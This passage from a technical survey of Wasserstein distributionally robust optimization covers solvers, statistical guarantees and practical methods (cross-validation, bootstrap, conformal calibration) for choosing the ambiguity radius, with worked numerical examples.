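a smooth version of the maximum that approaches the original surrogate as $\tau$ goes to zero, provided that $\nu$ covers the data space. Because it contains an average over random points, the trainer can estimate it by sampling, even if the loss is neither convex nor concave. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, mention recent algorithms for such sets that use stochastic gradient descent or Langevin sampling, which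 explores the data space with noisy gradient steps. Sampling does not remove the underlying difficulty, however. For small $\tau$, a few rare points with very high values dominate the average, and finding them can be as hard as the original maximisation.

The radius also loses part of its meaning, because the budget now limits concentration as well as movement. Suppose the data lie between 0 and 1, the transport cost is squared distance, $\nu$ is uniform and $\tau = 0.01$. For an example near the middle, the $Q_i$ that uses the least budget is close to a normal distribution centered on it. It uses 0.005 for transport and about 0.012 for concentration, a total of about 0.017. If all the examples are near the middle, a budget of 0.01, which would correspond to a radius of 0.1, leaves the ambiguity set empty. The empirical distribution is not in the set at any budget, because its divergence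 from the uniform distribution is infinite.

The divergence is never negative, so every distribution in the Sinkhorn set also lies in the Wasserstein ball with the same budget. The worst-case loss over the Sinkhorn set is therefore at most the worst-case loss over the ball, so it cannot serve as a certificate for the ball.

### Solving larger problems with oracles

Chen and colleagues keep the original ball and speed up the computation. They assume the loss is convex in the parameters and piecewise concave in the data, which is essentially the class that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn handle with a convex program. The transport cost must be convex in the destination. For $p = 1$, the main results also require either that the loss grow more slowly than distance or that the data space be bounded, so that a worst-case distribution exists.

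Their method divides the budget among the examples. Let $V_i(b_i)$ be the highest expected loss that the adversary can get from example $i$ with a local budget of $b_i$. The worst-case expected loss is then

$$\max_{b_1, \dots, b_n \ge 0} \Big\{ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(b_i) \; : \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \le \rho \Big\}.$$

For a trial multiplier $\lambda$, the algorithm chooses the $b_i$ that maximises $V_i(b_i) - \lambda b_i$ separately for each example. If the average of these budgets exceeds $\rho$, the algorithm raises $\lambda$; otherwise, it lowers $\lambda$. A final interpolation makes the average equal to $\rho$, so the radius keeps its meaning as the average budget.

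Computing $V_i$ is manageable because the adversary never needs to split an example between more than two of the $K$ pieces. The algorithm tries every pair of pieces and searches over how to divide the weight and the local budget between them. For each trial it calls an oracle, a subroutine that maximises one concave piece within a given transport cost of the example. Excluding time spent in the oracle, the running time grows linearly with the number of examples, quadratically with $K$ and polylogarithmically with the required accuracy.

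To train a model, the algorithm alternates between computing the worst-case distribution for the current parameters and taking a gradient step on the loss under that distribution. It returns the average of the parameters over all iterations. Reaching an error of $a$ takes on the order of $1/a^2$ iterations, as for stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss, but every iteration processes the whole dataset.

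Chen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with piecewise quadratic losses, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory. For ten examples with 500 features, it took about as long as the commercial solver MOSEK to compute the worst case for a fixed model. With 500 examples and three pieces, the new method finished, while MOSEK ran out of memory and Gurobi, another commercial solver, exceeded the ten-minute limit. When MOSEK finished, its worst-case value differed from the new method's by about one part in 100,000. Training for 50 iterations with 100 examples and 100 features took 160 seconds. The tests compared the method with general-purpose solvers, but not with stochastic gradient descent with a learned multiplier on problems that both can solve.

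The algorithm also returns a distribution that is least favourable for the trainer, meaning that even the best response to it has the highest possible expected loss. Chen and colleagues warn that training an ordinary model on this distribution can fail to produce a robust one if several models minimise the expected loss under it, because some of them may do badly on other distributions in the ball.

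The method mainly lets a trainer solve larger problems, rather than new types of problem. For a ReLU network, the oracle would have to find the worst input within a given distance of each example, which is the same NP-hard problem as before.

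## How large the radius must be for a statistical guarantee

The solution methods take the radius as given. If the radius is meant to cover sampling error, statistical theory can supply a value, which depends on the guarantee required. When there are many features, a ball guaranteed to contain the true distribution needs a radius that barely shrinks as the sample grows. Weaker guarantees, which are often enough for learning, allow much smaller balls.

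### The ball as a confidence set

Let the $n$ examples be independent draws from the true distribution $P$, and choose the radius so that the ball contains $P$ with probability at least $1 - \beta$. Whenever it does, the worst-case loss of any model is at least its loss under $P$. Therefore

$$\Pr\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \le \sup_{Q:\, W_p(Q, \hat P_n) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \ \text{ for every } \theta \Big\} \ge 1 - \beta.$$

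Because the bound holds for all models at once, it also holds for the model that the trainer picks after seeing the data. The minimum of the robust objective is therefore a certificate computed from the training data alone. With probability at least $1 - \beta$, the true loss of the trained model does not exceed it. A confidence interval for the loss of one fixed model does not protect against the optimizer's curse. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn base their finite-sample guarantee on this argument, which works for any number of parameters.

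### The curse of dimension

How large the ball must be depends on how fast the empirical distribution approaches $P$. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove the bound that most later work uses. Let $m$ be the dimension of the data. For $p = 1$, $m \ne 2$ and $\varepsilon \le 1$,

$$\Pr\big\{ W_1(P, \hat P_n) \ge \varepsilon \big\} \le c_1 \exp\big( -c_2\, n\, \varepsilon^{\max(m, 2)} \big),$$

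where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on the tails of $P$. The tails must be light, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\lVert Z \rVert^a)]$ is finite for some $a > 1$. Bounded data and normal data qualify. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\beta$ and solving for the radius gives

$$\varepsilon_n(\beta) = \Big( \frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\, n} \Big)^{1/\max(m, 2)},$$

provided that $n$ is large enough for the result to be at most 1.

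To halve this radius, the trainer must multiply the number of examples by $2^{\max(m, 2)}$. This factor is 4 in dimension 1 and 1,024 in dimension 10, where a dataset of 1,000 examples would have to grow to about a million. For images with 784 pixels, it is about $10^{236}$. Higher confidence requires only a slightly larger radius in high dimensions. With $c_1 = 1$, going from 95% to 99.9% raises the radius by 52% in dimension 1 and by 9% in dimension 10.

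This dependence on dimension would remain even with a sharper proof, because the empirical distribution is that far from $P$. Fournier and Guillin consider the uniform distribution on a cube and divide the cube into about $n$ smaller cubes with sides of order $n^{-1/m}$. With a probability that does not vanish as $n$ grows, about half of the small cubes contain no example, and a fixed share of the mass in each empty cube must move a distance of order $n^{-1/m}$.

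The same reasoning applies to 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions. Its density never exceeds $(2\pi)^{-5}$, so balls of Euclidean radius 1 around the 1,000 examples together hold at most 26% of the probability. At least 74% therefore has to move a distance of more than 1. For every possible sample, a Wasserstein ball centered on the sample needs a radius above 0.74 to contain the true distribution.

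In low dimensions a different obstacle sets the rate. Suppose that $P$ puts probability 1/2 on each of two points. The sample frequencies are typically off by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$, and that share of the mass must travel the whole distance between the points. The transport cost is then of order $n^{-1/2}$ for every $p$, so the radius, its $p$-th root, is of order $n^{-1/(2p)}$. Smoothness of $P$ does not help if the data form two separate clusters. Fournier and Guillin state their results for the transport cost; for light-tailed data, they translate into a radius of order

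$$\varepsilon \sim n^{-1/\max(m,\, 2p)},$$

with an extra logarithmic factor when $m = 2p$. The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the radius.

| Dimension | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Heavy tails require a larger radius. If $P$ has finite moments only up to order $q$, the expected transport cost contains a further term of order $n^{-(q-p)/q}$, because the sample tends to miss rare, remote points that account for much of the cost. For $p = 1$ and $q = 1.5$, that term is of order $n^{-1/3}$ even in dimension 1. When only these moments are finite, the bound on the failure probability also falls as a power of the radius instead of exponentially, so high confidence requires a much larger radius.

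### Why the formula overshoots

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons not to use $\varepsilon_n(\beta)$ in practice. First, one can extract $c_1$ and $c_2$ from the proof of Fournier and Guillin, but the resulting ball is so large that it misses $P$ with a probability far below $\beta$. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, later derived explicit bounds for the average distance. Second, the robust objective can exceed the true loss even when $P$ lies outside the ball. Third, the formula does not use the data, so two samples of the same size get the same radius even if one is tightly clustered and the other widely spread.

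They recommend calibrating the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping instead, but *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that a heuristic choice loses the coverage guarantee.

Simpler formulas exist for data with finitely many possible values. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, quote one by Zhao and Guan for $p = 1$,

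$$\varepsilon = B \sqrt{\frac{2 \log(1/\beta)}{n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest distance between two possible values. For $B = 1$, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, it gives 0.077. But the formula cannot hold at every sample size, because it does not involve the number of possible values. Take 10,000 equally likely values, each at distance 1 from all the others. A sample of 1,000 covers at most a tenth of them, so at least 90% of the mass must travel a distance of 1, and the true distribution is at least 0.9 away. For $K$ possible values, the average distance is at most $\tfrac{B}{2}\sqrt{K/n}$, which is small only when $n$ is much larger than $K$.

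### A certificate needs less than the whole distribution

A ball that contains $P$ gives a valid bound for every loss function, but training requires a valid bound only for the losses of the models under consideration. A far smaller radius can be enough for that.

For linear losses $\ell(z) = \langle a, z \rangle$, the guarantee can hold even when the radius is too small for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution. If the data space is unbounded, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus $\varepsilon \lVert a \rVert_*$. This is an upper bound on the true loss for all $a$ simultaneously if and only if the radius is at least the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. For the standard normal distribution in ten dimensions with 1,000 examples, that distance is below 0.14 with more than 95% probability, while containing the whole distribution requires a radius above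 0.74. Halving the radius needed for linear losses takes four times as much data in any dimension.

The gap arises because, by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the larger radius must be at least the difference between the sample average and the true mean of every function with Lipschitz constant 1. In ten dimensions these include very irregular functions, unlike the loss of any linear model. One is the distance to the nearest training example, which averages zero on the sample and more than 0.74 under the normal distribution.

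### Profile inference

In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference*, Blanchet and colleagues ask the ball to cover the best parameter instead of the true distribution. Let $\theta_*$ minimise the true expected loss, and let the loss be convex and differentiable in $\theta$, so that $\theta$ is optimal for a distribution $Q$ exactly when the expected gradient under $Q$ is zero. The profile function is the smallest budget at which the ball holds some distribution for which $\theta$ is optimal:

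$$R_n(\theta) = \inf_Q \big\{ \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P_n, Q) \; : \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; Z)] = 0 \big\}.$$

Blanchet and colleagues set the budget $\rho$ to the $1 - \beta$ quantile of $R_n(\theta_*)$, so that with probability $1 - \beta$ the true parameter $\theta_*$ is optimal for at least one distribution in the ball. They also show that, for the regression and classification models they study, swapping the minimum and supremum in the robust problem does not change its value. The robust solution is therefore optimal for some distribution in the ball, so it lies in the confidence region for $\theta_*$.

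The simplest case is estimating the mean of a real-valued quantity with squared loss. A value $\theta$ is optimal for $Q$ when $Q$ has mean $\theta$, and a cheapest way to give the sample the true mean is to shift every example by the same amount. With cost $|z - z'|^p$ this gives

$$R_n(\theta_*) = \Big| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n z_i - \theta_* \Big|^p.$$

The radius is the $p$-th root, which is the ordinary error of the sample mean. For 95% confidence it is about $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, half the width of the textbook confidence interval, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data. For $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$ examples, the radius is 0.062.

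In general, write $h(z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_*; z)$ for the gradient at the true parameter and $D h$ for its derivative with respect to the data. For $p > 1$, as $n$ grows,

$$n^{p/2} R_n(\theta_*) \;\to\; \max_\zeta \Big\{ p\, \zeta^\top H - (p - 1)\, \mathbb{E}_P \big\lVert D h(Z)^\top \zeta \big\rVert_*^{p/(p-1)} \Big\}$$

in distribution, where $H$ is a normal vector with mean zero and the same covariance as $h(Z)$. For $p = 2$ and the Euclidean distance, the limit is $H^\top M^{-1} H$ with $M = \mathbb{E}_P[D h(Z)\, D h(Z)^\top]$. A noisy gradient therefore needs a larger ball. If moving the data changes the gradient strongly, a smaller ball is enough.

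The budget falls as $n^{-p/2}$ and the radius as $n^{-1/2}$, whatever the dimension of the data. Blanchet and colleagues attribute the faster rate to the parameter having finitely many unknowns, whereas a distribution is infinite-dimensional. Their limit theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as $n$ grows, and that the gradient has finite variance and is smooth in the data.

The limit still depends on $\theta_*$ and $P$, so a usable radius requires an upper bound that depends on neither. For logistic regression with $p = 1$ and fixed labels, the trainer estimates the second-moment matrix of the features and simulates normal vectors with that matrix as their covariance. The radius is the 95% quantile of the vectors' norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With ten uncorrelated features of mean 0 and variance 1, the Euclidean distance and 1,000 examples, the radius is 0.135.

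A radius that gives a confidence region for the parameter with 95% coverage need not give an upper bound on the true loss with the same probability. In the earlier example of estimating a mean with squared loss and $p = 2$, the minimum of the robust objective is $(s + \varepsilon)^2$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation. With the radius $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and a large sample of normal data, this minimum exceeds the true loss about 99.7% of the time. If the data instead have a fourth central moment of 20 times the squared variance, that drops to about 82% because $s$ fluctuates more, although the confidence region still covers the true mean 95% of the time.

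Conversely, a certificate for the loss gives little information about the decision behind it. Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein penalisation as an endogenous breadth constraint in penalised mean-variance portfolio selection*, proves that the best portfolio can be almost entirely in one asset even when the differences in expected returns are bounded and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix have a positive lower bound. For example, if ten uncorrelated assets have equal expected returns, and one has variance 1 while the others have variance 100, the best portfolio without short-selling puts 92% in the low-variance asset. A trainer who also cares about the composition of the solution has to constrain it separately.

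### The square-root lasso and a test against cross-validation

For the square-root lasso, the radius is the penalty coefficient, so profile inference supplies a coefficient without any tuning. With normal errors, Blanchet and colleagues bound the limit of $n R_n(\theta_*)$ by $\frac{\pi}{\pi - 2} \lVert H' \rVert_\infty^2$, where $H'$ is a normal vector with the second-moment matrix of the features as its covariance. The resulting radius is

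$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\pi - 2}} \; \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\eta$ is the $1 - \beta$ quantile of the largest absolute coordinate of $H'$. The variance of the errors drops out, so the trainer need not estimate it.

For $m$ standardised features, $\eta$ is at most $\Phi^{-1}(1 - \beta/(2m))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With 300 features and 95% confidence, this gives a radius of 0.33 for 350 examples and 0.06 for 10,000. Doubling the number of features to 600 raises the radius by less than 5%. The paper prints the factor for this high-dimensional case as $\pi/(\pi - 2) \approx 2.75$, but the preceding theorem gives its square root, about 1.66, so the printed factor makes the radius larger than necessary.

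Blanchet and colleagues compared the prescribed coefficient with one chosen by cross-validation. In their simulation, three of the 300 or 600 features affect the response, and the noise has variance 100. The table gives average squared test errors over 100 runs with 300 features.

| Training examples | Profile inference | Cross-validation | Least squares without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 122.6 | 117.3 | 702.7 |
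| 700 | 118.0 | 115.5 | 178.4 |
| 3,500 | 108.4 | 113.8 | 114.8 |
| 10,000 | 106.0 | 112.8 | 107.7 |

Cross-validation did better with 350 and 700 examples, and profile inference did better with 3,500 and 10,000. The pattern was the same with 600 features. The advantage in large samples is doubtful evidence for profile inference, though, because cross-validation did worse than least squares with 10,000 examples. It could have matched least squares by choosing a penalty near zero, so the search may have covered a poor range of penalty coefficients.

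On a dataset of diabetes patients with 64 predictors and 142 training examples, the test errors were 0.60 for profile inference, 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 for least squares. Compared with cross-validation, profile inference mainly saves computation, because it trains the model only once. In the simulations, the worst-case loss exceeded the best achievable true loss in 96% to 98% of runs, close to the target of 95%.

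### An exact bound for general models

Profile inference needs a convex, smooth problem. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, return to certificates for the loss and cover neural networks as well. Most earlier bounds that avoid the curse of dimension are approximate: the true loss is at most the robust loss plus an error term that vanishes as $n$ grows. Le and Malick prove an exact bound, with no error term, under three assumptions:

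- The data space is compact, which for numerical data means closed and bounded.
- The transport cost is continuous and is zero only between identical points.
- The loss functions are continuous and form a compact family with a finite entropy integral $I$, a measure of the size of the family.

A model with $k$ parameters satisfies the last condition if the parameters are bounded and the loss is jointly Lipschitz in the parameters and the data. The integral $I$ then grows as $\sqrt{k}$. This covers ReLU networks but not classification error, which is discontinuous.

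Let $V(\rho)$ be the worst-case loss over the ball with budget $\rho$ around the sample, and $V_P(\rho)$ the worst-case loss over the ball with the same budget around $P$. Le and Malick show that if

$$\rho > \frac{A_1}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{and} \quad n > \frac{16 (A_1 + A_2)^2}{\rho_{\text{crit}}^2},$$

then with probability at least $1 - \beta$, $V(\rho)$ is at least the true expected loss for every model in the family. Here $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ is a critical budget, which must be positive. The constants are

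$$A_1 = 48 \Big( \ell_{\max} + \frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{low}}} \Big) \Big( I + \frac{2}{\lambda_{\text{low}}} \Big) + \frac{2 \ell_{\max}}{\lambda_{\text{low}}} \sqrt{2 \log \frac{2}{\beta}}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{96\, I}{\lambda_{\text{low}}} + \frac{4 \ell_{\max}}{\lambda_{\text{low}}} \sqrt{2 \log \frac{4}{\beta}},$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest absolute loss and $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ is a positive lower bound on the dual multiplier.

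The proof starts from the duality formula. Replacing the sample by $P$ changes the average surrogate by a sampling error, which we can count against the budget:

$$\lambda \rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\lambda] = \lambda \Big( \rho - \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\lambda]}{\lambda} \Big) + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda].$$

With high probability, the fraction is at most $A_1/\sqrt{n}$ for every model and every $\lambda \ge \lambda_{\text{low}}$. Minimising over $\lambda$ then gives

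$$V(\rho) \ge V_P\big( \rho - A_1/\sqrt{n} \big) \ge \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

The first inequality requires $\rho \le \rho_{\text{crit}}/4 - A_2/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the multiplier above $\lambda_{\text{low}}$. The certificate still holds for larger $\rho$ because $V$ never decreases. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the data, although the constants can. A linear model has one parameter per feature, so $I$ grows as the square root of the number of features.

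The theorem's constants are far too large for practical use. If $\ell_{\max}$, $I$, $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ and $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ are all 1 and the confidence is 95%, then $A_1$ is about 293 and the theorem needs about 2.6 million examples. For logistic regression with squared Euclidean cost, data in a ball of diameter 2 and weight vectors of length between 1 and 2, Le and Malick estimate that $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ is about 1/24,000. Then $A_1$ is larger than $5 \times 10^{10}$, and $A_1/\sqrt{n}$ falls below 1 only after about $3 \times 10^{21}$ examples. The true multiplier may be much higher than the estimate, and Le and Malick list the constants among the limitations of their work. The theorem justifies the rate at which a trainer may shrink the budget, but not a particular value for the budget.

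### The critical radius

A certificate is useless if the ball is so large that the adversary can push the loss to its maximum. Le and Malick locate this point with what they call the critical radius, which in the present terms is a budget:

$$\rho_{\text{crit}} = \inf_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_P \Big[ \min \big\{ c(Z, z) : z \text{ maximises } \ell(\theta; \cdot) \big\} \Big].$$

For each model, the expectation is the average transport cost of moving the true data to the points where that model's loss is highest. The critical budget is the smallest of these averages over all models in the family. In the four-example problem, the corresponding budget for the sample is 3.75, at which the error rate reaches 1.

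If $\rho \ge \rho_{\text{crit}}$, at least one model in the family has a worst-case loss around $P$ equal to its maximum loss over the whole data space. If $\rho$ exceeds $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ by $A_1/\sqrt{n}$, the same holds around the sample with high probability. The certificate for such a model guarantees only that its average loss is at most its maximum loss, which is true without any data. Other models in the family may still have informative certificates.

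A single degenerate model can reduce the critical budget to zero. A linear classifier whose weights are all zero has the same logistic loss everywhere, so every point maximises the loss and the adversary does not need to move any data. The theorem does not apply to a family that includes this classifier, so the results for logistic regression require weight vectors whose length stays above a positive minimum.

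Below the critical budget, Le and Malick also limit how pessimistic the certificate can be. If $\rho \le \rho_{\text{crit}}/4 - A_1/\sqrt{n}$ and $n > 16A_1^2/\rho_{\text{crit}}^2$, then for the cost $d^p$ and losses with Lipschitz constant $L$,

$$V(\rho) \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] + L \Big( \rho + \frac{A_1}{\sqrt{n}} \Big)^{1/p}$$

with probability at least $1 - \beta$.

The guarantee is weaker for the Sinkhorn ambiguity sets used in entropic smoothing. It is not exact, and the radius must stay above a fixed minimum however many examples there are. This minimum reflects how far the reference plan spreads each example on average.

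### The rates in common units

Profile inference and the exact bound both have a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it applies to the radius in profile inference and to the budget in the exact bound. Under a squared cost, the budget is the square of the radius, so a budget of order $n^{-1/2}$ corresponds to a radius of order $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 examples and all constants equal to 1, profile inference gives a radius of 0.01 and a budget of 0.0001, while the exact bound gives a radius of 0.1 and a budget of 0.01.

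| Guarantee | Budget $\rho$ | Radius $\varepsilon$ | Data to halve $\varepsilon$, $p = 1$ | Data to halve $\varepsilon$, $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball contains $P$ ($m \ne 2p$) | $n^{-p/\max(m, 2p)}$ | $n^{-1/\max(m, 2p)}$ | $2^{\max(m, 2)}$ times | $2^{\max(m, 4)}$ times |
| Some distribution in the ball has $\theta_*$ as its optimum | $n^{-p/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | 4 times |
| Exact bound on the loss of every model | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/(2p)}$ | 4 times | 16 times |

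For $p = 2$ and data in at most three dimensions, the exact bound therefore has the same rate as a ball that contains $P$. Its rate is better in higher dimensions.

The slower rate for $p = 2$ seems to come from the generality of the theorem. The proof uses only that the multiplier is at least the constant $\lambda_{\text{low}}$, but for smooth losses with $p = 2$ the multiplier grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ as the radius shrinks. Dividing a sampling error of order $n^{-1/2}$ by this multiplier gives a term of order $\varepsilon\, n^{-1/2}$, which a budget of $\varepsilon^2$ covers once $\varepsilon$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$. This rough calculation fails for models whose loss is nearly flat around the data, because their multiplier grows more slowly.

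### Budget left over for shift

All these results assume that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution of interest, $P$. If a share $q$ of them comes from a distribution of outliers $P_{\text{out}}$, the sample approaches a mixture of the two distributions. Chen and Paschalidis show that the $W_1$ distance between $P$ and that mixture is $q\, W_1(P, P_{\text{out}})$. If 5% of the examples are outliers and $W_1(P, P_{\text{out}}) = 2$, the ball needs a radius of about 0.1 to contain $P$, even with unlimited data. Even with that radius, the outliers are still part of the ball's centre and still influence the trained model.

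The exact bound also covers distribution shifts after training. The inequality $V(\rho) \ge V_P(\rho - A_1/\sqrt{n})$ sets aside $A_1/\sqrt{n}$ of the budget for sampling error, and the remainder protects against every distribution whose transport cost from $P$ is at most that remainder. A trainer who wants protection against a shift with transport cost 0.01 can set $\rho = 0.01 + A_1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the inequality holds at that radius. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes similar earlier results, which allow a radius that does not vanish and give guarantees under shift that do not depend on the dimension.

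## How the radius is chosen in practice

Theory gives a usable radius for a few regression and classification models. For other models, the constants in the theory are unknown or far too large. Practitioners then choose the radius from the data or from a judgement about what will change after training, and its meaning depends on how they choose it.

### Validation on a grid

The simplest procedure treats the radius like any other tuning parameter:

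1. Set aside about a fifth of the examples for validation.
2. List candidate radii, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and add zero.
3. Train one robust model per candidate on the remaining examples.
4. Keep the radius whose model has the lowest average loss on the validation examples.

In the last step, the trainer has to compare ordinary losses, because the minimum of the robust objective never falls as the radius grows. A trainer who compared robust objectives would always choose a radius of zero.

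The logarithmic scale helps because the trainer rarely knows the right order of magnitude in advance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use 28 candidates, namely zero and one to nine times each of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A finer or wider grid made little difference to their results. The grid has to suit the units of the data, and if the largest candidate is selected, the trainer should extend the grid to larger values.

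In $k$-fold cross-validation, each of $k$ parts of the data serves once as the validation set. The usual version picks the radius with the lowest average validation loss over the $k$ rounds. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead find the best radius in each round and average the $k$ results. In both versions, the trainer then solves the robust problem again on all the data. The selected radius is slightly too large for that last step, because it was chosen using smaller training sets. If the best radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the selected one is about 12% too large for $k = 5$.

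A radius chosen by validation estimates the radius that gives the lowest average loss on new data from the same source. It therefore accounts for sampling error but not for a later change in the source.

Validation also uses up data. In *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) avoids this by deriving the radius from a Bayesian posterior over the parameters of asset returns. In simulated markets with 10, 25 and 50 assets, tail risk was within 3 to 7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the best achievable, and lower than with a radius tuned on 24 months of validation data. On real data for 25 large US stocks, however, holding the stocks in equal weights gave a better ratio of return to risk than any of the distributional methods. The quality of a posterior radius also depends on the assumed model and prior.

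### Loss and reliability in the portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulate ten assets with average yearly returns from 3% to 30%, where assets with higher returns are riskier. The investor minimises the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. When distances are measured in the 1-norm, a radius of $\varepsilon$ adds $51\varepsilon$ times the largest share in the portfolio to this objective, so a larger radius again favours equal shares.

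They drew 200 training sets of each size (30, 300 and 3,000 examples). At every radius, they recorded the robust portfolio's true loss and the reliability, which is the share of training sets for which the certificate was at least as high as the true loss.

In all of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's simulations, the average true loss fell as the radius grew from zero to a critical value, then rose. Reliability never fell as the radius grew, and it climbed steeply towards 100% near the same critical radius. They could not prove that this pattern must occur. The radius with the lowest loss is therefore a delicate choice for anyone who also wants a certificate, because a slightly smaller radius raises the loss only a little but may greatly reduce reliability.

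Five-fold cross-validation gave slightly lower true losses and markedly higher reliability than a single hold-out set, but took five times the computation. Under both procedures, the selected radius shrank roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, as did the radius with the lowest true loss. A hundred times more data therefore divides the radius by about 10, whereas it divides the radius of a ball guaranteed to contain the true distribution of ten assets by only 1.6. The faster rate is plausible because the certificate's margin over the average loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the average loss of a fixed portfolio has an error of order $n^{-1/2}$.

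In a second experiment, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn bounded the probability that a fixed portfolio beats the three riskiest assets. The selected radius shrank even faster than in the first. They conjecture that a smaller radius is enough because this problem has no decision to optimize, so the ball has to guard against noise but not the optimizer's curse.

### Why the lowest validation loss gives no confidence level

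With a confidence radius, the certificate holds for a stated share of training sets, but validation doesn't measure that share. For example, in the newsvendor problem with $p = 1$ and unrestricted demand, the radius does not affect the order. All candidate radii therefore have the same validation loss, and validation can select zero. At radius zero the certificate is the minimum training loss, which on average underestimates the expected loss on new data. A trainer could therefore validate the radius properly and still report a certificate that fails for at least half of all training sets.

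When the radius does affect the decision, a second problem is that the same sampling luck influences both the choice of radius and the certificate. If a sample of returns happens to contain no crash, a small radius does well on the validation part. The average training loss, to which the certificate adds its margin, is also low. The procedure therefore tends to select a small radius for samples like this, which require a large one.

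To bound the loss of the selected model, a trainer can keep a third set of examples untouched until the end. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true loss is at most the average loss on 1,000 untouched examples plus 0.039. The bound holds whichever radius was chosen, but only for data from the same source as those examples.

### The bootstrap

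Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also choose the radius directly for reliability. They draw 50 resamples with replacement from the training data, each as large as the original dataset. Each resample leaves out about a third of the examples, which become its validation set. For each resample and candidate radius, they solve the robust problem and check whether the certificate is at least the average loss on the validation set. For a target of 90%, they select the smallest radius that passes in at least 45 of the 50 resamples, then solve the problem with that radius on the original data. With 28 candidates, they solve 1,400 robust problems to select the radius, compared with 140 for five-fold cross-validation.

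With targets of 90% and 75%, actual reliability was noticeably higher than the target. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that overlap between resamples biases the radius. Another likely cause is that a resample contains only about two thirds of the distinct examples, so a portfolio fitted to it overfits more than one fitted to the full dataset.

They applied the same bootstrap to ordinary training, where it chooses a constant to add to the minimum training loss. The reliability of that simpler certificate closely matched the target, so an investor who only wants a trustworthy upper bound doesn't need a Wasserstein ball. The reason to use one is that it also changes the portfolio, usually for the better in these simulations.

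A bootstrapped radius of 0.05 with a 90% target means the certificate should hold for about 90% of datasets of this size, for this loss and set of portfolios. The ball may still exclude the true distribution for most datasets.

### Three radii in quantile regression

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, compare a validated radius with a reliable one. Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of the response, for instance its 90th percentile, instead of the mean. They simulate data with 30 features, use the Euclidean distance with $p = 2$, and run 100 trials for each sample size from 10 to 10,000. The candidate radii range from 0.001 to 2. For each sample size they record

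- the radius that five-fold cross-validation selects, averaged over the trials,
- the radius with the lowest loss on 10,000 test examples, also averaged,
- the smallest radius at which the certificate is at least the test loss in 95% of the trials.

All three radii shrink approximately as $n^{-1/2}$, or by a factor of about 32 over the whole range of sample sizes, so the ratios between them stay roughly constant. If the reliable radius is twice the cross-validated one at 100 examples, it will still be about twice as large at 10,000. More data therefore doesn't turn a cross-validated radius into a confidence radius. A practitioner also can't determine the reliable radius from a single dataset, because finding it takes many trials and a large test set.

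The experiment agrees with a theorem in the same paper. For quantile regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ gives a valid certificate for every exponent $p$, under mild moment conditions. The exact bound for general models needs a radius of order $n^{-1/4}$ when $p = 2$.

### Conformal calibration across many tasks

A retailer that sets stock levels for hundreds of products can use earlier products to learn how large a radius has to be. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, studies this approach. One model predicts the centre of the ball, which need not be the empirical distribution. A second model predicts the radius from features of the dataset, such as its size and volatility. Split-conformal calibration then corrects the prediction:

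1. Take $T$ past tasks that played no part in fitting the two models. For each, compute the distance from the predicted centre to the true distribution and subtract the predicted radius.
2. Sort these $T$ differences and find the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (T+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$.
3. Add it to the predicted radius for the new task, and replace a negative result by zero.

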